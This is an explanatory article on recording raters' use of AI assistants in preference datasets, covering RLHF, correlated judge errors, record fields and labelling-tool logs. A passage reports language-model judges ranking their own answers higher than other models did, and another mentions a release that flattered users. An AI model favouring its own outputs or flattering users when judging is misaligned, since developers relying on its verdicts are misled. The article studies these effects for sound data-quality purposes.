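# Recording raters' declared use of AI tools in preference datasets

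## Preference labels, raters and the tools they use

A preference label is one person's judgment of which of two or more AI answers is better. Developers collect these judgments and train AI systems on them because most people find it far easier to choose between two answers than to write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. The person who gives the label, called a rater, may be a crowd worker, contractor, specialist or volunteer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from the choices of a chatbot's ordinary users, and notes that people now ask about subjects that hired raters may not know. A rater who meets an unfamiliar subject can ask another AI system about it, and the label will not show that they did.

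### From labels to a model's behaviour

Preference labels are important because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them to train language models, in a process with three steps. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. In the last step, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to write higher-scoring answers. No rater labelled these new answers, so the contractors' preferences influenced this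 step only through the reward model.

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number, r. The usual way to fit it, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. For each label, the training algorithm computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A 73%, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores more in the second case. The calculation does not include how the rater arrived at the choice.

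RLHF is now only one part of the training a language model receives after pretraining. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it alongside training on example answers and a newer method that rewards answers a program can check. Some methods also skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. According to Lambert, the distinctive role of preference labels is now to capture style and preferences that are hard to quantify. In these areas, it is also hard to check an AI system's judgment of which answer is better.

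### One comparison, three raters

In an invented example, a user writes that she takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has back pain, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. Answer A has several paragraphs under headings. It warns that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys, and suggests taking paracetamol and talking to the pharmacist. Answer B says in two friendly sentences that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine.

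Ruth judges alone. She trusts A because a doctor once gave her mother the same warning, and she chooses it despite its length.

Tomas doubts the warning, so he asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen can interfere with lisinopril and reads that it can. He then compares the tone, length and usefulness of the two answers himself and chooses A.

Ines has forty more comparisons to finish. She pastes the question and both answers into a chatbot, asks which is better, and copies its verdict, A.

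The dataset gains three identical rows, each with the question, the two answers and a mark beside A. An assistant is an AI system that a rater consults while judging, as distinct from the models whose answers the rater compares. An assisted label is one that a rater gives after consulting an assistant about that item. The term covers both Tomas's label, for which he took one fact from the assistant, and Ines's, which relied on the assistant for the whole judgment. It does not cover Ruth's label.

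### Why the difference can matter

Ines's label may reflect what the assistant regularly favours, whether or not people favour it too. For example, the assistant may favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models rank answers to 620 questions from practising US physicians. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank about 1.3 places better out of eight. Longer medical answers may well be better, so this does not prove a bias. Still, the assistant may have picked A for its length, which Ruth counted against that answer.

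When many raters copy the same AI assistant, a near tie among people can become a firm preference in the labels. Suppose that 55% of raters, judging alone, prefer response A. The best-fitting reward model then scores A higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. If half of the raters instead copy a single assistant that picks A, A's share rises to 77.5% and its lead to about 1.2 points, six times as large. The language model will train towards this larger lead.

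People followed AI suggestions closely in at least one related task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowd workers to tag quotations from community conversations with themes from a fixed list. Without help, a majority of five workers applied only 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the software displayed GPT-4's suggestions, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%, and labelling the suggestions as AI-made did not prevent the rise. Where the software highlighted the suggested tags in advance, the share that all five workers applied rose from 8% to 38%. Researchers usually treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable data, but much of the agreement here came from workers seeing the same suggestions. The effect may differ in size for preference labels, because comparing answers is a different task and workers who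 seek out help may treat it differently from workers who are shown it.

Agreement matters because dataset builders often rely on having many raters to cancel out mistakes. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five copy one assistant that is right 90% of the time, each label is more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. A reward model fitted to thousands of labels has the same weakness. Scattered errors largely average out, but an error that many raters share can't be distinguished from a preference in the labels.

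Evidence on LLM judges, language models that evaluate answers in place of people, suggests that having raters use different assistants would not restore their independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from three different companies on preference pairs with trusted labels. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the standard formula, n correlated votes are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation, so these three votes are equivalent to about 1.4. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, while three independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 98%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss in a panel of nine models. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items,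 and independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In both studies, the models judged without people. Raters who copy their assistants' verdicts would also copy all of the overlap in errors, and raters who only look things up would pick up a smaller part, which these experiments didn't measure.

The company that trains a model may also make the assistant that its raters consult. If the same developer made Ines's chatbot and the model that wrote answer A, that developer's next model learns partly from its predecessor's judgments, recorded as a human rater's. Ansari and colleagues give a reason to worry about this. They had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, write answers and rank them, then compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did,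 by 1.22 places on average and nearly three at most, although the team had hidden which model wrote each answer. When the team pooled each company's two models, the gap was 1.27 places, but that figure still includes each model's ranking of its own answer.

A model that prefers its own answer may be right, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several attempts to separate favouritism from real quality. The comparison by Ansari and colleagues deals with part of the problem, because every judge ranks the same text. Even the two Qwen models, whose answers came last overall, ranked those answers higher than the rest of the panel did. The comparison cannot settle whose ranking is more accurate, because the outside judges are also language models and the physicians' review is incomplete.

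Even Tomas's narrow question could have got him a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judging model marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself, and that this inflates scores most for models from the judge's own provider. If the chatbot made the same mistake as answer A, Tomas's check would have confirmed it.

### What help does for accuracy

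An assisted label can still be a good one. Ruth happened to know about ibuprofen, but another unaided rater might have preferred the friendly answer and steered the model towards unsafe advice.

The case for AI help is strong on questions of fact. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had crowd workers judge whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate. Working alone, they were right 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, so a worker who copied its every verdict, as Ines did, would have improved the data. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, below the 71.3% accuracy of the workers' majority vote.

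The researchers then varied what workers saw on those hard sentences. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This helped when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made workers less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong, and the overall gain disappeared. Tomas's use of an assistant is close to the evidence-only condition, while Ines's is an extreme version of the condition that added reasoning and a verdict. In a later round, with more practiced workers, evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

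While building their SynPref-40M dataset, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*) tested how giving raters help affected preference labels. They trained reward models on labels made under different conditions and averaged each model's scores on a set of benchmarks. The average was 71.4 when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers. It rose to 72.1 with machine-written notes on what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 with access to search engines and AI assistants. The experiment did not test search engines and assistants separately, so the assistants' share of the gain is unknown. The researchers concluded from their labelling work that language models are more reliable than human raters on mathematics and code, where few raters are expert in everything they have to judge. They also saw strong biases in the models, which differed from model to model.

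Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion, but is weaker evidence. Unaided raters matched the reference labels on 81% of objective pairs, compared with 87% for a combination of language models and human curation. On subjective pairs, the figures were 76% and 77%. Raters had assistants available when they made the reference labels, which biases the comparison towards assistance.

The harm from unrecorded AI help therefore depends on what the label is for. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* suggests that researchers ask whether they want data that represent human behaviour, preferences and opinions, and whether the diversity of those responses matters. Unrecorded AI help does the most damage when both answers are yes. Jain and colleagues similarly describe human preferences as the one area where people are by definition more accurate than AI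 systems. But a single comparison usually involves both fact and preference, and the rater gives one label for both. For example, an assistant may be more reliable than the rater on whether ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril, but how much detail a worried person with a sore back wants to read is a matter of preference.

### Recording the help

Provenance is the history of who or what produced a piece of data, when, and by which steps. Metadata are data that describe other data, such as the date stored with a photograph. A tool-use record is provenance stored as metadata. It belongs to one label and lists the assistant, the model version and the mode of use. The model version is the exact release the assistant ran on that day, recorded separately because a company can replace the model and keep the product's name. The mode of use is what the assistant did for the rater, from looking up a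 fact to choosing the label. With such records, Tomas's row would show that a chatbot checked one claim, Ines's that a chatbot made the choice, and Ruth's that she used no assistant.

Raters' use of AI is easier to record when the help is part of the labelling software. Schroeder and colleagues and Jain and colleagues built it in, so they knew which model had produced the help, what each worker saw, and how workers without it behaved. Such software can record use automatically in a log. When raters find help on their own, in another window or on a phone, the dataset's builder has much less information. *Prevalence and Prevention* found this kind of use among crowd workers who wrote summaries and had not been instructed to use AI. The record of such help usually has to be the rater's own declaration.

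Raters who declare that they used AI are not necessarily admitting to wrongdoing. The same article warns against treating the use of a language model as cheating, and asks whether text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic. It is similarly unclear whether raters have used an AI tool when a search engine shows them an AI-written summary above its results. Anyone who wants tool-use records has to decide what to record and how, find out whether raters' declarations are true, and work out what analysts can still learn from the labels when some records are wrong or missing.

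## What a record of tool use says about one label

Tomas could describe his use of a chatbot in a sentence. A tool-use record splits that sentence into three fields (assistant, model version and mode of use) so that an analyst can sort and count thousands of labels. Each field needs a rule for doubtful cases, because raters who do the same thing but fill in the form differently will appear to have behaved differently.

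### Which tools count as an assistant

A tool belongs in the assistant field if it used AI to generate text or a verdict about the item, and the rater read that output before submitting the label. This rule applies whether or not the rater asked for the output. The crowd workers Schroeder and colleagues studied never requested suggestions, but the suggestions still changed their answers.

A chatbot clearly counts as an AI tool. The entry should give the product's name and how the rater accessed it, since a company may run different models behind its website, phone app and API. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a set of reporting rules for health economics, also includes the access method among the details researchers should report.

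When a search page shows an AI summary, the rater has used an assistant only if they read the summary. For example, a rater who searches for "ibuprofen lisinopril" and reads the summary above the links has used one, but a rater who skips it and opens a hospital's page has not. Search engines also use machine learning to rank the links, but if ranking counted, nearly every label that involved a web search would be recorded as assisted, and the field would no longer be useful. Raters may not remember whether they read the summary, so the form needs a "not sure" option.

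Machine translation tools also pass the test, though many raters wouldn't think of them as AI. Suppose a rater with weak English uses one to read both ibuprofen answers, and compares the translations. If the tool made answer B sound less friendly, she saw a smaller difference between the answers than someone reading the originals would.

A spellchecker usually doesn't affect a rater's label. If it only corrects the comment that a rater types to explain a choice, it had no part in the choice. A dataset that includes such comments should have a separate record, attached to each comment, of any help with writing it, because anyone who trains a model on the explanations will want to know who wrote them.

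Browser helpers are awkward to record because some act without being asked. A sidebar that summarises whatever page is open may summarise both answers before the rater has read either. The summary is AI output about the item, so it counts as tool use if the rater reads it. The rater may not know which company's model wrote it, in which case the accurate entry is the helper's name with the model marked as unknown.

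The people who run a project can also give raters AI help. Liu and colleagues let their raters use search engines and AI assistants but prohibited full reliance on language models for the label. To save time, they also had language models mark many of the responses correct or incorrect in advance, so that raters no longer had to query a model themselves. They still call the result human annotation. That fairly describes who was responsible for the final judgment, but an analyst would also want to know which labels began with a model's correctness mark. Their published list of permitted assistants has more than ten models from five developers, but because it covers the whole project, it can't identify the model that influenced any one label.

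### Which model was behind it

A provider may replace the model behind a product's name, and may also route each question to one of several models. Two raters who ask the same chatbot the same question on the same afternoon may get answers from different models.

Reporting rules in several research fields address this problem. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for public administration, asks for the model's name, version and date of access. It treats the date as vital for models on a company's servers because companies update them often. For political science, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) adds the settings and any changes that researchers made to the model. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist that researchers complete and publish with a study, rules out labels such as "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4" and gives "GPT-4o-mini-2024-12-17"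 as an example of a sufficient name.

Researchers do not always record this much detail. The completed checklist for *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gives a GPT-4o snapshot dated 27 March 2025 for one of the paper's two experiments, along with the months of use. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reproduces the instruction to avoid generic names but lists the model only as "gpt-4o", with no date. For *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the researchers used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter offers no fixed snapshots, so they identified each model by its OpenRouter name and the date of access.

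Unlike researchers who choose their own models, a rater in a chat window often sees only a product name, a model family or a setting such as "Auto". The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) require researchers to always report the configuration visible to them, even for commercial tools such as ChatGPT. A rater can do the same by copying what the screen shows.

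The version field works best as two entries. In the first, the rater copies the name on the screen, and the software adds the date and time. In the second, the dataset's builder later compares these with the provider's release history and enters the release that was probably running, or a short list of candidates. Separate entries let an analyst tell the observation from the inference.

Reporting rules for research also cover settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Chat users usually can't see the temperature, but they can see whether web search was on. That is worth recording because it may affect an answer to a factual question as much as a new model release would. Some chatbots also draw on a user's earlier conversations, so another rater might not get the same answer even if the version was recorded perfectly.

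With preference data, unlike in most research, the analyst can compare the tool's version with the models that wrote the answers. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference, so Ines's copied verdict deserves more suspicion if her chatbot ran on the model that wrote answer A. If a provider later admits that one release flattered its users, an analyst with versions or dates can find the labels it may have affected.

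### What the assistant did

A scale of five modes of use covers most cases, here with the ibuprofen comparison as the example:

1. Looking up a fact. The rater asks whether ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril, as Tomas did.
2. Translating or explaining. The rater asks what "strain the kidneys" means in practice, or reads an answer in another language.
3. Criticising an answer. The rater asks what is wrong with answer B.
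4. Suggesting a label. The rater asks which answer is better, reads the verdict and weighs it.
5. Choosing the label. The rater submits the assistant's verdict without weighing it, as Ines did.

The further down the list a mode is, the less of the comparison the rater does. The order is approximate, since a poor translation of both answers can distort a judgment more than a sound criticism of one sentence. A rater may also use several modes on one item, so the form should accept more than one.

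The entry should describe what the rater read, which can differ from what the rater asked for. If Tomas had pasted in both answers along with his question about lisinopril, the chatbot might have added that answer A was safer. He would then have seen a verdict on the comparison, and "looking up a fact" would no longer describe the help he received.

Suggesting and choosing are the hardest modes to tell apart. In both cases the assistant displays a verdict and the rater submits the same one, so the difference is in what the rater thought in between. A rule like that of Liu and colleagues permits one and prohibits the other, which gives raters a reason to report the permitted one. A builder who doubts that raters can report this difference can merge the two modes into "saw a verdict on which answer was better", which is less informative but easier to check.

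General checklists are too coarse here. GUIDE-LLM has an item for the degree of automation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* answers it with "human-in-the-loop" and then explains that two of its researchers compared the machine-written texts with expert-written ones. Without that explanation, "human-in-the-loop" would describe Tomas and Ines equally well.

### Evidence that the mode matters

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that an assistant's name and version don't predict its influence, so recording the mode as well could be useful. One AI system produced all the help, yet its evidence alone raised workers' accuracy, while the full display with reasoning and verdicts did not. Search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference, and neither did a display in which the system argued for both verdicts.

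On the sentences the system got wrong, even a verdict with only a confidence score beside it made workers less accurate than they were without help. A bare verdict had no statistically significant effect, but workers who saw one still did slightly worse than unaided workers, so this doesn't prove that bare verdicts are safer. The experiment supports a distinction between evidence and verdicts much better than it supports finer distinctions among kinds of verdict.

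Schroeder and colleagues compared variations of one mode of tool use, in which the AI suggests a label. Their pre-registered experiment collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers. In the main part, five workers tagged each of 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. A control group saw no suggestions. One group saw GPT-4's tags listed under each quotation, another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a third saw the suggested tags already highlighted among the answer options.

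Workers took longer with help, spending about 78 seconds on a quotation with either list and 66 seconds with highlighted tags, compared with 54 seconds in the control group. Part or all of the increase may come from an extra question that asked the assisted groups to rate the suggestions. All three assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers than the control group did. In a repeat of the listed-tags condition with conversations from Boston, the increase in confidence was not statistically significant, though workers again felt that they understood the community better. About 12% of answers to the test questions on basic understanding were wrong, with no significant difference between groups. A rater's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a record of help, because help can raise confidence without measurably improving understanding.

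The suggestions also changed which tags were common. The majority applied the tag for basing a vaccine decision on data to 4 of the 200 quotations without help, and to 19 with GPT-4's suggestions. An analyst who used the assisted tags would have concluded that data mattered to many more people in these conversations. The assisted tags also made GPT-4 look better at the task. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. Developers could overrate an AI judge in the same way if they test it on preference labels from raters who consulted that judge's model.

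In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied errors that people leave uncorrected in pre-filled forms. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure described as coming from an AI, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They randomly varied whether workers had to type the right figure when they rejected one, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus.

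Workers missed 18% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, about 23% of figures taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, and 69% of errors that they could find only by applying the task's definitions. The mode of tool use was the same throughout, but the errors varied in how hard they were to recognise. This matters for preference labels because raters are likely to ask for a verdict when they can't judge an answer themselves, which is also when they are least able to notice that the verdict is wrong. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused, and some workers would have misread the definitions unaided.

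Neither experiment involved choosing between two answers. The tagging task is closer to preference labelling, since people can reasonably disagree about both. But its percentages don't transfer, because a worker who accepts a suggested tag can still add others, while a rater who accepts a verdict rejects the other answer. Checking emissions has a correct result, so it resembles the factual part of a comparison, such as whether the warning about lisinopril is true. Participants in both experiments also received help without asking for it. Raters who seek help may be more willing to follow it, or they may be more careful and check it. The findings make it reasonable to expect that raters tend to accept suggestions and miss errors they lack the knowledge to see, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

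There is some evidence that AI suggestions also sway people on matters of taste. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), raters saw an AI system's top two answers to each question. The suggestions sometimes led raters away from a correct answer, including on questions about the humour of cartoon captions or the similarity of films. This evidence comes from reading individual cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

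Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give a newer reason for care in filling in the mode. They collected judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. One form of help offered up to three possible answers with reasons. Another split the task into smaller questions and was meant to leave the uncertain ones to the rater. On items that the model got wrong on its own, the most common answer among three raters was right about 36% of the time without help, and only 21–22% of the time with either form. They call these comparisons observational, so the help may not account for the whole drop.

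On questions about cultural knowledge, the tool that split up the task filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions. Raters therefore mostly reviewed a model's answers, although the tool was designed for them to supply missing ones. A mode inferred from the tool's design would have been wrong for most of these sessions.

### When the help came

A rater who picks answer A and then asks a chatbot for its opinion has chosen independently of the chatbot, but a rater who asks first may not have. If the chatbot prefers A, both submit A, and the assistant, version and mode can be identical. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it.

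The record should include whether the rater had chosen before seeing the assistant's output. It would be better still for the software to save that first choice, so that the dataset contains both an unassisted label and the final one. An analyst can then count how often raters changed their choice after seeing the output, and in which direction. A rater's later statement that "I had already decided" is weaker evidence, because agreement with the assistant can make an uncertain first impression feel like a decision.

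Advice about one item can also affect later labels. Suppose Tomas's next comparison is about naproxen, a related painkiller, and he remembers what the chatbot told him about ibuprofen. He consults nothing, so the new label is unassisted by definition, even though the chatbot has influenced it. He might also have picked up a standard from the chatbot, such as preferring answers that mention a pharmacist, and applied it for the rest of the day.

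Beck and colleagues tested for one kind of carry-over and found none. Workers treated the last seven figures much the same whether the first three were right or wrong. This suggests that a few early errors don't quickly change how much people trust an AI system. The result doesn't show whether facts or standards carry over, because workers learned nothing from the figures that they could use on the next table. The software also didn't save the order in which each worker saw the tables, so the researchers couldn't study the effects of order more closely. With a rater number and the item's position in the session, an analyst can at least compare labels that follow an assisted one with labels that don't. Asking raters about earlier advice would be more direct, but it relies on them noticing the influence.

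### None, not asked and declined to say

An empty field can mean that the rater used no assistant, that the form didn't include the question, or that the rater refused to answer. The label is known to be unassisted only in the first case, so the record needs a different code for each case.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels. Raters declared that they used an AI assistant for 300, stated that they used none for 400 and declined to say for 100. The other 200 come from an early version of the form that didn't include the question. If the builder records only declared use and leaves the field blank otherwise, an analyst who reads blank as "none" will calculate that 30% of the labels were assisted. Among the 700 labels with an answer, the rate is 43%. Among the 800 labels for which the form included the question, it is between 37.5% and 50%, depending on how many of the 100 labels without an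 answer were assisted. This range assumes that everyone who answered told the truth.

"Don't know" needs a code as well, mainly for the version. A rater who can't name the model has still answered the question about use, and an analyst shouldn't lose that answer because one detail is missing.

### A complete record for Tomas's label

The table gives a full record for the ibuprofen comparison. Larkspur is an invented chatbot.

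| Field | Entry | What an analyst loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Item 412, rater 17, 23rd of 60 in the session; chose A | The link to the rater's other labels, and any test for carry-over |
| Status | Used an assistant | The difference between no use, no question and no answer |
| Assistant | Larkspur, on its website | Any way to find labels that share one assistant's errors |
| Version on screen | "Larkspur 4, Auto"; web search on | The only direct observation of the model and its settings |
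| Date and time | 14 September 2026, 10:42 UTC | The means of matching a product name to a release |
| Version identified later | Larkspur 4 of 2 September, or its smaller variant; "Auto" chooses between them | The comparison with the models that wrote the answers |
| Mode of use | Looked up a fact; saw no verdict on the answers | The difference between Tomas and Ines |
| Subject of the help | Whether ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril | The chance to check whether the assistant was right |
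| Order | Read both answers, asked, then chose; no first choice saved | Whether the judgment could have been independent |
| Earlier advice | None that he was aware of | Influence from previous items |
| Basis | Tomas's declaration, straight after the label | The difference between a declaration and a usage log |

The software can fill in the label details, the time and the basis, and the builder adds the later version entry, so the rater only has to fill in the other seven fields. Raters in the project by Liu and colleagues spent between ten seconds and five minutes on a pair, so a form that takes twenty seconds would triple the time spent on the quickest pairs. Extra work can also change the answers. In the emissions experiment, workers rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected. A form that opens six more questions after "used an assistant"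 gives raters a similar reason to answer "none".

The subject of the help is the easiest field to drop. It matters to someone auditing individual labels, but an analyst working with thousands will seldom read it. The question about earlier advice can go next, because the rater number and position in the session allow a rough check. Dropping the version on screen loses more information. The assistant's name and the date may still narrow it to a few releases, but if the product routes requests among models, no one can later recover which one answered. The order is worth keeping wherever raters ask for verdicts, but matters less if they only look up facts.

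The mode should be the last field removed. If its options include "none" and "declined to say", it can replace the status field, reducing the form to one question about what AI did for the rater on this item. The answers would distinguish Ruth, Tomas and Ines, but they would not show whether Ines and forty other raters had all copied the same chatbot, so the assistant's name is the first field to add back.

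## Asking raters, logging their tools and inferring use afterwards

Tomas supplied almost all the information about AI use in his record. Nobody else knows that he asked a chatbot about lisinopril, so the dataset's builder has to ask him and trust his answer. For other labels, the labelling software may have provided the AI help and logged it. The builder can also try to infer AI use afterwards from the response or from how the rater produced it.

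A declaration can cover any tool, including a chatbot on the rater's phone, but it depends on the rater's memory and honesty. A usage log doesn't depend on either and can record the exact model version and time, but it covers only tools inside the labelling software. Inferring use afterwards requires no cooperation from the rater, but it works best on written text, and raters often give a preference label with a single click.

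### What one click reveals

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* shows how AI use can be inferred from text. The researchers trained a classifier on two sets of summaries of scientific abstracts, one written by people before language models were in use and one written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. They ran it on new summaries from 161 crowd workers and checked the results against data on copying and pasting, which the classifier had never received. The classifier marked 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied and pasted text, and 9% when the worker had not.

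A classifier can use the dozens of word choices in a summary, but Ruth, Tomas and Ines each gave only the letter A. The builder could ask a chatbot for its verdict and compare that with a rater's label, but one match is weak evidence. Suppose that 30% of raters copy a certain chatbot and the others agree with it 75% of the time anyway. After one match, the probability that the rater copied rises from 30% to 36%. Forty matches in a row would be much stronger evidence, since an unaided rater would produce them about once in 100,000 attempts. But this works only if the builder has guessed the right chatbot and the rater copies nearly every time. Peer prediction, which compares raters' answers with one another, also relies on patterns across many labels.

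A rater's behaviour can also suggest AI use. Appen, a company that sells training data, studied crowd workers' keystrokes, mouse movements and timing, and found fewer keypresses and deletions when they worked with AI. A rater who only clicks A has no typing to compare, but copying still leaves a trace, and the easiest way for Ines to get both answers into a chatbot is to copy them from the page. Copying doesn't prove AI use, though, since a rater may also copy a drug's name into an ordinary search engine. *Prevalence and Prevention* warns that a builder who blocks copying to discourage AI use loses this clue. Some newer tools can also read selected text without any copying.

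The time a rater spends on a task is also an unreliable sign of AI use. Workers who said they had used a language model for their summaries spent 21.9% less time on the task, but in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers who saw suggestions spent more. Tomas probably took longer than Ruth because he looked something up, and Ines probably took less time than either.

Some projects ask raters to explain each choice. A text classifier can estimate whether the rater or an AI tool wrote the explanation, but not which of them made the choice. A rater could copy a chatbot's verdict and explain it in her own words, or choose alone and have a chatbot tidy her comment.

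### Asking the rater

If Tomas is questioned straight after each label, he still remembers what he asked a chatbot. After sixty comparisons he may recall using one "a few times", but an analyst can't tell from that whether he used it for item 412. *Prevalence and Prevention* asked workers only once, after the task, which was enough because each worker had written a single summary. However, the question was about ChatGPT, so a worker who had used another company's assistant could truthfully have answered no. A form for raters should ask about AI tools in general and give examples.

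The disadvantage of asking every time is that it slows raters down. A form that takes 20 seconds adds about 556 hours to 100,000 labels. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues gives only a rough idea of how long a single question takes, because their assisted workers had to read suggestions as well as answer one extra question. They took 12 to 37 seconds longer per quotation in total.

A builder can save most of this time by asking some of the questions less often. If raters mostly stay with one chatbot, the form can ask for the assistant and the version on screen once per session, let raters correct the entry when they switch, and ask only for the mode after each label. With sixty labels in a session, thirty seconds for the opening questions and three seconds for each mode question, 100,000 labels need about 97 extra hours instead of 556. Raters also no longer have a reason to answer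 "none" to avoid a long form.

Another option is to give raters the full form after a random tenth of labels. This gives a fair estimate of how common each mode is, if raters answer truthfully, but leaves the other nine-tenths of labels without a record, and these need the code for "not asked".

With a single tick-box marked "I used AI", an empty box is ambiguous. A row of buttons with the five modes, "none", "not sure" and "prefer not to say" avoids this problem and usually takes one click as well.

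Free text is more useful for the assistant's name, since no list will include every browser helper. But raters will write "GPT", "chatgpt" and "the usual one", and someone has to work out which of these are the same product. A short list of common assistants, with a text box for any others, keeps most entries consistent.

The wording of the question also matters. "Did you use AI to do this task?" can sound like an accusation, and Tomas has to decide whether checking one fact counts. "What help did you use on this comparison?" is more neutral, especially if the options include search engines and translation tools as well as chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues told workers, before the closing questions on understanding and confidence, that the answers would not count towards their performance, and asked them to be honest. The researchers did not compare this wording with any other, and the questions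 were not about hidden AI use, so its effect on declarations is unknown.

A project also has to keep its promise not to penalize raters who report AI use. If it pays less for assisted labels or bans the raters who report them, other raters will find out, and they already have reasons to hide AI use from the people who pay them. Prohibiting AI assistants and then asking raters whether they used them may be the worst combination. *Prevalence and Prevention* cautions that strict measures can reduce use while making the remaining users less willing to admit it.

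### How labelling software links a suggestion to an answer

When the labelling software shows raters a model's suggestion, it can record where the suggestion came from, so nobody needs to ask the raters. For example, a project might run a model over its comparisons in advance and show raters the model's choice already selected. Label Studio, a labelling tool, stores the model's choice as a "prediction" and the rater's answer as an "annotation". Its documentation page *Get annotation by its ID* lists a field named `parent_prediction`, which holds the ID of the prediction that the annotation started from. An analyst can use that ID to look up the prediction and find the model's name in its `model_version` field.

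Argilla, another labelling tool, keeps "suggestions" and "responses" in the same record. Argilla's *rg.Suggestion* gives each suggestion a `question_name`, a `value`, and optional fields for its `score`, its `type` (model or human) and the `agent` that made it. The analyst matches suggestions to responses by record and question. A third tool, Potato, which Schroeder and colleagues used for their experiment, logs each request for help. According to Potato's *Behavioral Tracking and Analytics*, each request has an `ai_usage` entry with the suggestions shown and the one accepted.

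| What an analyst needs | Label Studio | Argilla | Potato |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | `model_version` | `agent` | No field in the sample log |
| What it suggested | `result`, in the prediction | `value` | `suggestions_shown` |
| The link to the answer | `parent_prediction` | Same record and `question_name` | `suggestion_accepted` |
| Time taken | `lead_time`, for the whole task | No field in the suggestion | `time_to_decision_ms`, from suggestion to decision |

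A field meant to identify the model can be filled in vaguely or left empty. Label Studio's *Update prediction* describes `model_version` as a tag for filtering tasks and choosing which predictions to show, and the examples in the import guide include "one" and "two". The exact release is recorded only if the builder enters it. Argilla has no separate version field, so the release has to go into `agent` with the model's name, and that field is optional. In *Dataset Card for test_v3*, a test export from Argilla, one row has the question "Do you need oxygen to breathe?", the suggestion "yes" and the answer "yes". The `agent` column is null, so the file doesn't show what suggested the answer.

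An annotation in Label Studio also has a `last_action` field, which can be "prediction", meaning that the annotation came from a prediction. But the field holds only the latest action, so a later one such as "submitted" can replace it. `parent_prediction` is therefore the safer field for finding assisted labels. *List all annotation history items for annotation* gives access to a log of every action with its time, which shows the order of events.

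In Label Studio, a project setting copies predictions automatically into new annotations. The prediction stays read-only, so the analyst can compare the original suggestion with the final answer. If the two differ, the rater changed the suggestion. If they match, `parent_prediction` shows that the label started from a suggestion, but not whether the rater considered it before submitting.

Potato's log also records a `source` for each change to an answer, such as `ai_accept` when the rater accepts a suggestion and `user` when the rater clicks directly. If a rater reads the suggestion "A" and then clicks A by hand, the source is `user`, so the analyst also has to check `suggestions_shown` to notice that the label was assisted.

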